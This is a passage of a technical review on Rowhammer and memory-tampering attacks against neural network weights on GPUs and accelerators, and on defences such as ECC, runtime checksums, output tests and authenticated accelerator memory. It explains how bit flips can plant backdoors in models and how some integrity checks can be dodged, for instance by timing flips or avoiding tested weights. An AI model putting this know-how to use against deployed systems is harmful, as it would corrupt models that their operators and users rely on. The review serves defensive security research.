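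Practical codes protect more data with fewer extra bits, but any two valid patterns must still differ in at least four places. NVIDIA has not published its code, but Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they observed that the A6000 stores eight check bits for every 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. Eight check bits can guarantee the four-place difference for at most 120 bits of data, so either the actual layout differs slightly from the inferred one or some double flips can go undetected.

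Defeating error correction takes two flips in the same 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among m blocks of memory, about n²/2m pairs will share a block, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. A bank of the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million 16-byte blocks. At GDDRHammer's rate of 95 flips per bank, only about one bank in 1,900 would contain a pair, and the card has 384 banks. At GPUThor's rate, each bank would contain about 12 pairs on average, close to the 13 that Lin and colleagues counted. The same estimate gives 66 for the A5000, where they counted 77. Error correction thus withstood the earlier attacks because flips were rare, and failed when they became common.

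Across the four cards, GPUThor produced 387 double flips within 16 bytes and two triple flips, all with ECC off. Lin and colleagues could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* presents the flips as results with ECC on and says the takeover worked on all four cards with it on, but the paper supports neither claim.

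In the tests with ECC on, the A6000 detected 94 errors that it could not correct. It also "corrected" one triple flip to a wrong value by flipping a fourth bit, as in the small example. The card counted this as a successful correction and kept running, so a similar error in a model's weights would raise no alarm.

### A detected error is still an outage

When one of these workstation cards detects an error it can't correct, it stops every program running on it and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour. If each repair took 0.3 hours, which is typical for a cloud machine, the card would be out of service 22.7% of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day. The reset removes the altered weights because the operator has to reload the model. With ECC, the attack therefore makes the model unavailable, which is usually less harmful than having it give wrong answers.

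The card can also run out of spare memory rows. After each uncorrectable error, it retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. In the tests, the A6000 had its ninth such error in a single bank within 18 hours and flagged itself as defective.

Detection also comes slightly too late, because programs on the card keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after a detected error and can use the corrupted data in that time. Lin and colleagues showed that this is long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU is off, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for this. With the IOMMU on, they had to rely on the single triple flip. In both cases the attacker was the only user of the machine and needed about four days to prepare, then less than two minutes to take over the host. Someone who rents a machine by the month has enough time for this, but the result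 for a properly configured host depends on one lucky flip on one card.

NVIDIA has changed its advice accordingly. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarises the company's August notice for the operators of those computers. According to the summary, they should combine ECC with the IOMMU, prefer data-centre products where security matters most, review which users share a GPU, and watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and resets. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update will not fix the problem.

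Monitoring error counts should expose most attacks of this kind, because an attacker who needs a rare triple flip will cause many ordinary flips first. Lin and colleagues note that the card's counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so an operator has to look for the early increase.

### Data-centre GPUs

The largest models usually run on server GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use stacked DRAM chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 in 2025. A year later, GPUThor also produced none on an A30, another server card with HBM, or on several newer cards with GDDR6. The tests covered one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards and used an attack tuned to the older workstation cards. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA likewise reports no flips on cards with HBM2e, the version in the A100.

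These results are encouraging but do not show that HBM is immune. In laboratory tests that Lin and colleagues cite, researchers attached HBM2 chips to a programmable test board and flipped bits after opening a row about 20,000 times, compared with about 12,300 times on the A6000. An attacker on a real GPU has less control than those researchers had, but the physical weakness exists. HBM2e and later versions also have error correction inside the memory, which can hide single flips from testers. A low count can also reflect a weak attack, as it did on the A6000, where the known number of flips in four banks rose from 8 to 57,247 in a year.

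Nobody has yet reported a bit flip of any kind on an A100, although press coverage has suggested that GPUThor can take over machines with that card. The paper claims only that a triple flip would get past the A100's error correction too, because it is of the same strength. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, which would make it harder for an attacker to shut out other customers.

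Some NVIDIA server GPUs can split their memory so that cloud customers never share a memory bank, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns a whole GPU to one customer. Lin and colleagues expect either arrangement to stop one customer from hammering another's weights, but they did not test this.

### Flips the attacker did not want

An attacker who only wants to break a model can use almost any large error, but a backdoor is harder to install. The simulated attacks flip only a few carefully chosen bits. On a real chip, hammering flips every weak cell within reach that holds the vulnerable value, so it can also change other weights in the same 4,096-byte page, which contains 1,024 weights in 32-bit format or 4,096 in 8-bit format.

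Roy and colleagues measured the difference on their three DDR4 modules, in a desktop computer running two small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They reproduced several attacks, including OneFlip, which in theory needs to change only one bit of a 32-bit model. OneFlip worked well with ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak cells. On the Samsung module, ResNet-20's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 90% to 64.2%, and the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer only 66.7% of the time. With VGG-16, which normally scores above 93%, accuracy fell to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules, a drop that an operator would soon notice.

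Another attack, Don't Knock, targets at most one bit per page of 8-bit weights. For VGG-16 on the Micron module, it used 112 pages, but the hammering caused 3,409 flips, about 30 for each intended one. The 8-bit format helped keep accuracy on ordinary inputs near 92%, but the trigger worked in only about 63% of cases.

Roy and colleagues' own attack starts from the map of weak cells and treats every flip as part of the backdoor. For each page of weights, it tries likely places in memory, applies all the flips that the chip would produce there, and measures the altered network's behavior. It keeps a placement only if the trigger works more often and ordinary accuracy remains acceptable. Different chips therefore lead to different backdoors. On the Micron module, the backdoor for the 8-bit VGG-16 took 391 flips in 23 pages. Across all three modules, both networks and both number formats, the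 trigger succeeded at least about 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 83%.

*BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a similar approach for a GPU that is built into the main processor and shares the computer's DDR4 memory. This attack also records the flips that the memory can produce, then builds the backdoor from them.

The *ROBBIN* results are less impressive than the 90% suggests, because the flips account for only part of it. The trigger, a specially computed patch of 10 by 10 pixels on an image of 32 by 32, produced the attacker's answer 49% of the time in a 32-bit ResNet-20 with unaltered weights and 62% of the time in the 8-bit version. The flips also lowered ResNet-20's ordinary accuracy by about five points, a far larger drop than Bai and colleagues' simulated backdoor caused in a different classifier. A routine accuracy test of the running model would have a fair chance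 of detecting that loss.

However, the operator would have to test the copy in memory, because an auditor who loads the model from disk will examine a clean copy. After every reload, the attacker has to place the weights and hammer again.

A defender can also use the same map of weak cells. Roy and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-20 off every page of the Micron module that they knew to be vulnerable. Accuracy returned to 91%, and the trigger worked no more often than it does on an untouched model. This defence would make 7.1% of the memory unavailable to the weights on the best of the three modules and 60.9% on the worst. It also relies on a complete map, and stronger hammering may reveal weak cells that the map lacks.

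### Overwriting weights without Rowhammer

A program with sufficient privileges can instead write new weights directly into memory. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues computed patches for a model's parameters and wrote them into the memory of a running process, on both Windows and Linux, so that the model misbehaved on inputs of the attacker's choice. They kept the patches few and small to reduce the risk of a crash or other signs an operator might notice.

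This attacker doesn't need weak cells, a map of the chip or lucky data placement, and causes no collateral flips that could spoil the backdoor. The type of memory doesn't matter either. ECC can't help, because the memory controller computes new check bits for whatever a program writes, so the altered weights are valid data. Detecting them requires a check that depends on something the attacker can't rewrite, such as a secret key on the chip.

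Getting the privileges is the hard part. Stolen passwords and software bugs are the familiar ways to do it, and the page-table attacks on GPUs are a newer one. Rowhammer is of little use to an attacker who already controls the operating system, and it matters most on shared machines.

None of the papers and notices discussed here reports an attack of either kind on a deployed model outside a laboratory. When GPUHammer appeared in 2025, TechSpot wrote that nobody was known to be exploiting it. GPUThor's code is not yet public, and The Next Web gives its release date as 15 November 2026. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because few operators would investigate a model that misbehaved briefly and recovered after a restart.

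## Fast checksums in a running model

A hash of the model file can't reveal changes that Rowhammer or a privileged program later makes to the copy in memory. Detecting those changes requires reading that copy repeatedly while the model runs, and the time each check takes limits how often the system can check.

### What it costs to hash every weight

Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *ModelShield* (2021), measured how long such checks take for three small image classifiers with 8-bit weights on a consumer graphics card. After each inference (one run of the model on an input), their software hashes every layer and compares the results with stored hashes before it sends the answer. They tried SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, and xxHash, a faster function that also mixes its input thoroughly but does not stop someone from constructing two inputs with the same hash. The table gives times in milliseconds.

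| Network | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 | 28.72 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 | 74.29 | 12.52 | 0.19 |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 | 164.20 | 22.12 | 0.37 |

SHA-256 took between 1.7 and 7.8 times as long as inference. A hash function processes its input one block at a time, and each step depends on the previous result, so a GPU can't run the steps in parallel. Guo and colleagues therefore cut each layer into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel, and then hash the list of results. With n blocks in c chunks, this takes about n/c + c steps, which is smallest when c = √n. For 10,000 blocks, the number of steps falls from about 10,000 to about 200. Combined with xxHash, this method reduced the hashing time to less than 2% of the inference time.

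These hashes need no key and sit in the same memory as the weights, so an attacker who alters the weights could try to change the hashes to match. ModelShield argues that a Rowhammer attacker can't do this, because it would require flipping about half of a hash's bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, and the cells in one memory row flip in only one direction. That argument doesn't cover an attacker who can write to memory freely, as the page-table attacks on GPUs allow.

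Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than these classifiers. Checking all their weights once per answer is still probably more practical than *SilentStriker* (2025) suggests. That paper, which presents an attack that keeps a language model's output fluent, says scanning billions of parameters takes too much computation to be practical. But most language models read all their weights from memory for every token they generate, so a hash computed as fast as the weights are read would add about as much time as one extra token. The small processors in cameras and vehicles have less spare computing power, and designers have looked for checks that need less computation.

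### RADAR: a few bits of a masked sum

*RADAR* starts from the observation that one attack, progressive bit search, mostly flips the top bit of 8-bit weights, which changes each weight by 128. In 100 simulated attacks on each model, with ten flips per attack, this was true of all 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. A check that reliably detects a change of 128 would therefore catch nearly all of them.

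The method divides each layer into groups of G weights. The members of a group are not neighbours. With a spacing of 8, for example, one group contains the weights at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120, an arrangement called interleaving. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, then determines which weights enter the group's sum with their own sign and which with the opposite sign. This is the mask. From the resulting sum M, the method keeps only two bits, which together amount to

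signature = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 4,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod 4 means the remainder after division by 4.

The operator computes the signatures before deployment and stores them on the chip. While the model runs, the processor recomputes a group's signature when the weights arrive in its cache, before using them. If the signature has changed, the processor sets the whole group to zero.

Flipping one top bit changes M by exactly 128, which always changes the signature. Two such flips in the same group either add up to 256, which also changes the signature, or cancel and leave it unchanged. Without the mask, an attacker can make them cancel by raising one weight and lowering another. The mask forces the attacker to guess which flips will cancel, and the guess will be wrong half the time. Interleaving also hides which weights share a group.

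Smaller changes are harder to detect. A change of d, where d is less than 128, alters the signature only if it carries M past a multiple of 128, which has a probability of about d/128. Flipping the second-highest bit of a weight should go undetected half the time, and flipping the lowest bit 127 times out of 128. *RADAR* reports that an attacker who avoids the top bits of ResNet-20 needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do comparable damage, and proposes adding a third signature bit to counter this. If those 30 flips fell in separate groups, a two-bit signature would almost certainly detect at least one, but about half of the damaged groups would go undetected and remain in use.

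In ResNet-18, the check detected an average of 9.6 flips out of 10. With groups of 512 weights, the signatures took up 5.6 kilobytes, and inference took 1.83% longer on a simulated eight-core processor. A 13-bit cyclic redundancy check for each group would have needed 36.4 kilobytes and about five times as much extra time. ResNet-20, which is much smaller, used groups of eight weights. Its signatures took up 8.2 kilobytes, and inference took 5.27% longer. Larger groups save storage but make it more likely that two flips fall in the same group and cancel out. Without interleaving, detection in ResNet-20 fell to about 7 flips out of 10 at a group size of 64.

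If an operator reloads the model after any alarm, the check needs to detect only one of the flips. *RADAR* tested this on a layer of 512 weights, with ten random top-bit flips in each of a million rounds. The check missed the attack in about one round in 100,000 with groups of 32 and one in a million with groups of 16. The second rate is based on roughly one missed attack, but it agrees with a simple estimate. Ten flips go undetected only if they fall into the 32 groups in pairs, with probability about 945/32⁵, and all five pairs then cancel, with probability 1/32. The product is about 0.9 in a million.

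The paper also tested an attack by someone who knows about the checksum but not the key or the spacing. The attacker adds ten flips to the usual ten, each in the direction that should cancel one of the original flips. In ResNet-20, detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it.

### HASHTAG: a chained hash of selected layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaces the sum with a hash and saves time by checking only the layers an attacker is most likely to choose. It scores each weight p by (p × g)², where g is the weight's gradient, then ranks the layers by the average of their five highest scores and checks the top few.

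For each checkpoint they compute a Pearson hash, which uses a table T containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The hash h starts at a fixed value, and each weight x, read as one byte, updates it:

h = T[h XOR x].

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The value of h after the last weight is the layer's 8-bit signature. The weights enter the hash in a secret order, so an attacker who knows the method and the table still can't compute the signature. Each checkpoint needs 257 bytes, one for the signature and 256 for the table.

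The check always detects a change to a single weight. Since T contains each number once, two different inputs to a step never give the same output. The altered weight therefore changes h, and each later step preserves the difference. If a second weight also changes, exactly one of its 256 possible values would restore the original h, so the chance of missing the change is 1/256, or about 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate by altering between 2 and 16 elements in random streams of 1,000. Their paper gives (1/256)^l as a lower bound on detection when l layers each have several altered weights, but this is the chance of missing the attack in all of them.

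Each of six networks was attacked 50 times with progressive bit search. Checking one layer was enough to detect every attack on AlexNet and VGG-11. Two layers were enough for ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, three for ResNet-34, and five of 53 for MobileNetV2. There were no false alarms, because unaltered weights always produce the same hash. Detecting all 50 attacks on a network is still compatible with a true miss rate of a few percent.

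To compare their method with *RADAR*, they raised the number of checkpoints in ResNet-18 to seven, which covered all the flips in their attacks. This took 1.8 kilobytes and 0.01% of the inference time. They report that this is 183 times faster than *RADAR*, but that figure compares a measurement on a real ARM processor with *RADAR*'s simulation of a different one, and the seven checkpoints cover only a third of the network's layers.

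The method's main weakness is that it skips the other layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers they check, yet they test an attack that isn't designed to avoid those layers. Flips in less sensitive layers do less damage, as Rakin and colleagues' attacks on single layers of VGG-16 showed, but an attacker who can make more flips could target those layers, which the method doesn't check. Checking every layer with a chained hash is slow. At a billion table lookups a second, a single chain through a model of seven billion bytes would take seven seconds, although software could hash separate layers in parallel.

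Both methods were built for 8-bit weights, but Abumandour and colleagues attacked high-precision parameters. *RADAR*'s two-bit signature doesn't suit a 32-bit bias, because flipping one bit can change the stored number by a multiple of 512 without changing the signature. A Pearson hash could process a bias's four bytes like any other bytes. Checking these parameters too would add at most about 11% to the data read in the classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested.

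### Testing the two checks against reordering

Neither paper tested reordered weights, but the effect follows from the definitions. For example, a group of four weights, 5, −3, 7 and 2, with the mask signs +, −, +, −, has a masked sum of 5 + 3 + 7 − 2 = 13. The table shows the effect of exchanging two weights.

| Exchange | Order of the weights | Plain sum | Masked sum | Two-bit signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
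| none | 5, −3, 7, 2 | 11 | 13 | 00 |
| first and third | 7, −3, 5, 2 | 11 | 13 | 00 |
| first and second | −3, 5, 7, 2 | 11 | −3 | 11 |
| first and fourth | 2, −3, 7, 5 | 11 | 7 | 00 |

A plain sum never detects an exchange of two weights. The mask helps only if it gives the two positions opposite signs and the exchange moves the sum across a multiple of 128. Exchanging the first and second weights takes the sum below zero, so *RADAR* would detect it. Exchanging the first and fourth changes the sum from 13 to 7, which crosses no multiple of 128 and leaves the signature unchanged.

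Exchanging weights a and b at positions with opposite signs changes M by 2(a − b). If the weights differ by 20, the chance of detection is 40/128, or 31%, and about half that if the signs are as likely to match as to differ. Moving a whole memory block is riskier for the attacker. Suppose the attacker exchanges two blocks of 64 weights, each interleaved across 64 groups, and every weight stays in its original group. If the signs varied independently from group to group, the exchange would escape all 64 signatures only about once in 50,000 attempts. But if the 16-bit key gives every group the same pattern of signs, the two positions have equal signs either in all 64 groups or in none, and half of these exchanges would escape all 64 signatures. When weights move into other groups, no choice of signs can cancel the change.

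A Pearson hash depends on the order of its inputs, as a small table for the numbers 0 to 3 shows. Let T[0] = 2, T[1] = 0, T[2] = 3 and T[3] = 1, and start from h = 0. The sequence 1, 3 gives T[1] = 0 and then T[0 XOR 3] = T[3] = 1. The sequence 3, 1 gives T[3] = 1 and then T[1 XOR 1] = T[0] = 2. The hashes differ, so the check would detect the exchange. But the sequences 1, 2 and 2, 1 both end at 3, so the check would miss that exchange. An exchange changes two positions, so the guarantee for single changes doesn't apply, and with a full table of 256 numbers about one exchange in 256 should escape detection. HASHTAG would also raise an alarm at a function-preserving permutation, which does no harm.

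The hash tree in ModelShield also depends on order, because its last step hashes the chunk results in sequence. If it added the results instead, an attacker could swap whole chunks undetected. Designs for protected accelerators that add their MACs therefore have to bind each one to its block's address.

### Detectors for language models and compiled programs

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects faults without reading the weights directly. After each user's prompt, the software runs the language model on a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and compares the numbers from the model's last layer with a stored reference. Any difference counts as a fault. This works as a checksum because each number in that layer depends on a great many weights. The test has to produce only one token, and it added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time.

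The method detected more than 97% of 500,000 random single-bit flips in a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights in 8-bit floating point. Across all the models, the detection rate was above 94%, and it approached 100% when several bits flipped at once. The method can also detect faults in caches and arithmetic circuits, which a checksum of memory would miss. Because it compares outputs, it should also detect most harmful reorderings, but Tahmasivand and colleagues describe only tests with bit flips.

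The test can't detect changes to weights that its input doesn't use. A language model looks up a row of weights for each token, so a test input of 200 tokens uses at most 200 of those rows. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test also misses changes to any expert that processes none of the input's tokens. An attacker who knows the test input could change only the weights it doesn't use, which suits a backdoor triggered by a rare word. The exact comparison also requires arithmetic that gives identical results every time, but parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which can change the rounding.

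Abumandour and colleagues tried another output-based detector, DeepDyve, which compares a network's answers with those of a smaller network. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after their attack but could not restore the correct answers.

Some companies compile a network into a standalone program that contains the weights and the machine code for the arithmetic. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes attacks that flip bits in that code. These attacks needed 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights. A checksum of the weights can't detect changes to the code because the weights stay the same.

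In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every bit of the code in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The code of a built-in check is just as vulnerable to bit flips. In one of their examples, a single flip turns a number-copying instruction into two instructions that end the current function, so a checksum comparison further down never runs.

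Their defence, BitShield, avoids relying on a single comparison. For each answer, it measures how far the network's output probabilities are from a uniform guess and computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights. If the total size of the gradient falls outside the range found on the training data, widened by a margin, the program reports an attack. The compiler scrambles the weights used in this calculation by XORing them with the correct checksum of the program's code, and the running program unscrambles them with a checksum of its current code. If a bit flip has altered the code, the two checksums differ, the weights are unscrambled incorrectly, and the result will probably fall outside the range. Ordinary checksum comparisons before each layer also stop the program early if nobody has disabled them.

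Chen and colleagues tested BitShield in simulated Rowhammer attacks by adversaries who knew its whole design. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without an alarm or a crash. BitShield reduced the success rate from 98.75% to 2.49% and increased running time by an average of 2.47%. None of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded, but 187 of the 2,500 on weights did. BitShield's checks detected 63% of all the attacks. The published mitigation rate of 97.51% is higher because it also counts 2,434 attacks in which the adversary found no usable bits and 143 that did too little damage. An adversary who avoided up to 90% of the weights that influence the check succeeded 15.29% of the time.

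This gradient test is statistical, so it protects weights less reliably than a comparison with stored values. NeuroPots modifies the weights and then checks a fingerprint of them. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, it stopped all the attacks on weights, while BitShield stopped 92.52%. But NeuroPots lowered the model's accuracy by 1.38% and does not protect code.

### The gap between two checks

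A check shows that the weights were correct when it read them, but they can change afterwards. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If a check runs every t seconds and the model answers r requests a second, a bit flip at a random moment affects an average of rt/2 answers before the next check. With a check every ten minutes and 20 requests a second, that is 6,000 answers. An attacker who knows the schedule can flip a bit just after a check and affect 12,000.

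An attacker might also avoid detection by restoring the weights before the next check. Guo and colleagues regard this as impossible with Rowhammer, because each cell flips in only one direction. An attacker who can write to memory freely can restore them.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks can still be safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite tens of thousands of memory accesses for each flip, days of searching for vulnerable bits in memory with ECC, and about 30 hours per memory bank to find a useful flip on a GPU. But most of that time is preparation, which the attacker can do in advance. Once he knows the weak cells, he can flip a bit very quickly. The GPU figure is also out of date, since GPUThor produced thousands of flips per bank.

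Checking more often won't reveal a change that the check has already missed, because the altered weights keep giving the same signature until the operator picks a new key or order. HASHTAG lets the operator change the secret order at any time, which gives another chance to detect the change, provided he computes the new signature from a clean copy of the weights.

ModelShield and LM-Fix narrow the gap by running after the model has computed an answer and before the user receives it. *RADAR* closes it for attacks on external memory, because the processor checks the cached copy it is about to use. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit that does the same on the path from memory to the arithmetic units. The circuit detects every single-bit flip in the weights it protects, causes no delay and adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. However, it requires a new chip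 and stores its check data in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. The paper's fault model assumes that no errors occur in those layers, but an attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

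## Keyed authentication of accelerator memory and the re-permutation attack

If a circuit that checks weights on their way into the chip also holds a secret key, it can detect deliberate changes even when the attacker controls the memory, the bus and the host computer. Several research groups have designed accelerators that work this way. They use secret keys both to encrypt the weights and to authenticate them, and the authentication is what stops tampering.

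### Why encryption alone does not stop tampering

Most of these designs use AES, a standard cipher, in counter mode. The chip does not run the weights themselves through the cipher. It encrypts the address of a memory block, PA, together with the block's version number, VN, under a secret key K. The result is a string of random-looking bits, the pad, which the chip combines with the data by XOR:

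C = P XOR AES_K(PA, VN).

P is the data and C is the value stored in memory. When the chip reads the block back, it XORs C with the same pad to recover P. It can compute the pad while the data are still in transit, so decryption adds little delay. The chip never reuses a pad, because every block has its own address and every write raises the version number.

Suppose an 8-bit weight has the value 5, or 00000101, and its part of the pad is 11010010. The memory then holds 11010111. If an attacker flips the top bit of that byte, the chip decrypts 01010111 to 10000101, which is −123. The same flip in unencrypted memory has the same effect. The attacker doesn't need to know the weight or the key, so counter mode gives no protection against a bit flip at a chosen position.

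An attacker who knows the weights, as anyone does with a public model, can XOR them with the stored bytes to recover the pad, then use the pad to encrypt weights of his own for that address.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless offers encryption without authentication as an option. Its accelerator never releases secrets unencrypted, whatever data it works on, so privacy does not depend on the data being correct. But a chip in this mode would compute with altered weights and return a wrong answer in encrypted form.

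### What the MAC has to cover

To detect changes, the chip checks a MAC for each block it reads. With an 8-byte MAC, an attacker's guess has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. Which changes the MAC can detect depends on what it is computed from besides the data.

| Tampering | MAC of the data alone | Data and address | Data, address and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value | detected | detected | detected |
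| Exchange two blocks along with their MACs | missed | detected | detected |
| Restore an old block along with its old MAC | missed | missed | detected |

The last column is the formula in *MGX*, which computes the MAC from the encrypted data, the address and the version number. The final entry holds only if the version number is genuine. A general-purpose processor can't predict how often a program will write to each block, so it has to store the version numbers, and there are too many to fit on the chip. If they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old block along with its MAC and version number, and the MAC check will pass.

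A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, protects the version numbers. For four of them, v₁ to v₄, the chip computes

h₁₂ = H(v₁, v₂), h₃₄ = H(v₃, v₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄),

where H is a hash function. Only the root has to stay on the chip. To check v₃, the chip fetches v₄ and h₁₂ from memory, recomputes h₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with its own copy. An attacker can restore old values everywhere in memory, but they won't lead to the current root. After each write, the chip updates the hashes on the path from the changed version number to the root.

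Elbaz and colleagues pointed out that with a single hash for all of memory, the processor would need to read the whole memory to check any one block. With a tree, it only needs to check the path from that block to the root. Sixteen gigabytes of memory contain about 268 million blocks of 64 bytes, and a tree that branches eight ways at each node needs ten levels to cover them. The chip can often stop before the root, because a node it has already checked and cached is just as trustworthy.

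### The cost in memory traffic

An 8-byte MAC for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the data the chip has to move. Intel's SGX, a feature that shields part of a program's memory from the rest of the computer, also keeps a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block. According to *MGX*, this adds another 11%, not counting reads of the tree.

Caching MACs reduces this overhead, but less for neural networks than for ordinary programs. Shrivastava and Sarangi explain in *Securator* that a 64-byte cache line holds eight MACs, which cover only 512 bytes of data. A network streams through its data and seldom returns to the same place soon, so the chip gets little use from each line before it needs the next. In their simulations, about 35% of lookups in an 8-kilobyte MAC cache missed.

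Hua and colleagues simulated Intel-style protection on an accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU, a chip for neural networks. The protection increased memory accesses during inference by 35.3% and made inference take 1.25 times as long.

### Version numbers that need no storage

GuardNN and MGX avoid most of this overhead because a neural network writes to memory in a pattern known in advance, so the accelerator can compute the current version number from a few counters instead of looking it up.

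Weights are the easiest case because they don't change during inference, so all of them can share one version number. This is safe because the address also goes into the pad and the MAC. *MGX* increases the number when the operator loads another model, so blocks of the earlier model fail the check if someone puts them back. GuardNN also picks a new memory key at the start of each session, which makes recordings from previous sessions useless.

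The intermediate results that one layer passes to the next do change, so *MGX* builds their version numbers from the layer number and a count of the inputs so far. If the layer number takes up eight bits of a 64-bit version number, the other 56 allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ inputs before the chip has to change its key. At a million inputs a second, one key would last more than 2,000 years.

Because memory holds no version numbers, the chip doesn't need a hash tree to protect them. It still needs MACs, but larger blocks reduce the space they take up. The accelerator on which Hua and colleagues based their prototype writes 512 bytes at a time, so one MAC per 512 bytes is enough. An eight-byte MAC would then add 1.6% to the data. In simulation, the complete scheme raised memory traffic during inference by 2.4%.

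The paper gives the average slowdown as 1.05%, probably a misprint for a factor of 1.05, or 5%. Its comparison table lists that factor for VGG-16, and the text calls it a 5% overhead. *MGX* reports a slowdown of less than 1%. Hua and colleagues also built GuardNN on an FPGA, where it ran up to 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. That prototype encrypts memory but does not authenticate it, so all their authentication results come from simulation.

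Memory MACs can't detect that the weights were wrong when they arrived. GuardNN therefore receives the weights directly from the remote user over an encrypted connection and hashes them on arrival. It also hashes the sequence of instructions the host sends. At the end, the chip signs the hashes of the weights, input, output and instructions. The user can then check that this particular chip ran the intended model in the intended way, even if the host's operator is dishonest. Loading VGG's weights took 43 milliseconds and setting up the session keys took 23, and both happen only once per session.

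### One MAC for a whole layer

Shrivastava and Sarangi remove the remaining MACs from memory. Their accelerator computes a 32-byte MAC for each 64-byte block it reads or writes, XORs these MACs together in a few on-chip registers, and compares the totals.

Suppose a layer writes a partial result with MAC a, reads it back, and then writes the final result with MAC b. The next layer reads the final result. The total for writes is a XOR b, and so is the total for reads if nobody changed either block in between. A layer with thousands of blocks works the same way, and the chip can read them in any order because order doesn't affect an XOR.

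In simulations, this was 20.56% faster than TNPU, a competing design that keeps a MAC for each block. In the same simulations, GuardNN ran 75% slower than an unprotected accelerator, a far worse result than its designers reported. The 2022 preprint of *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) had put the slowdown at 44%. One reason for the discrepancy with the designers' results is that Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated GuardNN with a MAC for every 64 bytes instead of every 512. They consider larger blocks impractical because a layer would have to read data in the same chunks in which the previous layer wrote them. This objection doesn't apply to weights, because no layer writes them during inference, so the operator could arrange them to suit the layer that reads them.

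The scheme also suits weights less well in how it checks repeated reads. The accelerator may read the same weights several times, and the paper proposes a separate register for such read-only data. After an even number of reads, the MACs should cancel to zero. However, two reads of the same altered block also cancel to zero. For a layer's inputs, the chip catches the alteration by comparing the first read with what the previous layer wrote. For weights, it would need a reference total computed when the owner loads them, and Shrivastava and Sarangi do not explain how the chip would get one.

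Their design also excludes networks whose memory accesses depend on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the input determines which experts the chip reads. A single total for all the experts in a layer would match only if the chip read every one of them, which would remove the benefit of selecting experts. A designer could keep one total per expert, and the table of word vectors at the start of a language model would need similar treatment. *MGX* is better suited to such models because each of its MACs covers one object that the chip reads as a whole, so skipping an object doesn't affect the checks on the others.

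### Three tags in two orders

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "re-permutation attack" on checks that XOR together the MACs of a layer's blocks. The attack works if each MAC depends only on the contents of its block.

Suppose a layer consists of the blocks A, B and C, whose MACs, shortened to four bits for illustration, are 1010, 0110 and 0011. The attacker moves C to the front.

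| Order in memory | MACs in that order | XOR of all three |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1010, 0110, 0011 | 1111 |
| C, A, B | 0011, 1010, 0110 | 1111 |

The total matches the expected value, so the chip accepts the layer. The attacker needs neither the key nor a forged MAC. Any rearrangement of the layer's blocks passes because it doesn't change the total, just as swapping two weights doesn't change a plain sum.

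The fix is to compute each MAC from the block together with its address, version number, layer number and position in the layer. Moving C to the front then changes the MACs of A, B and C. If the new values were 1000, 0111 and 1101, the total would be 0010, and the chip would reject the layer. A wrong order would still pass one time in 16 with 4-bit MACs, but only one time in 2⁶⁴ with 64-bit MACs.

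With this change, a block's MAC depends on the block's position. The XOR of all the MACs is still the same whatever order the chip combines them in, so the chip can read the blocks in whatever order suits the computation. Xuan and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write, in their longer 2026 paper, that the change breaks the commutativity of XOR.

### Whether any published design has the flaw

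Both papers by Xuan and colleagues discuss Securator as the existing design that XORs a layer's MACs, and a reader could easily conclude that the attack breaks it. Securator's formula for the MAC of a block is

MAC = SHA-256(secret, layer, feature map, version, block index, data).

A feature map is one channel of a layer's intermediate results. The formula includes the block's position, so exchanging two blocks changes both MACs and almost certainly the total. Shrivastava and Sarangi state in their security analysis that including the address prevents attackers from swapping or duplicating blocks. The April 2022 preprint has the same formula and predates *SeDA* by more than three years.

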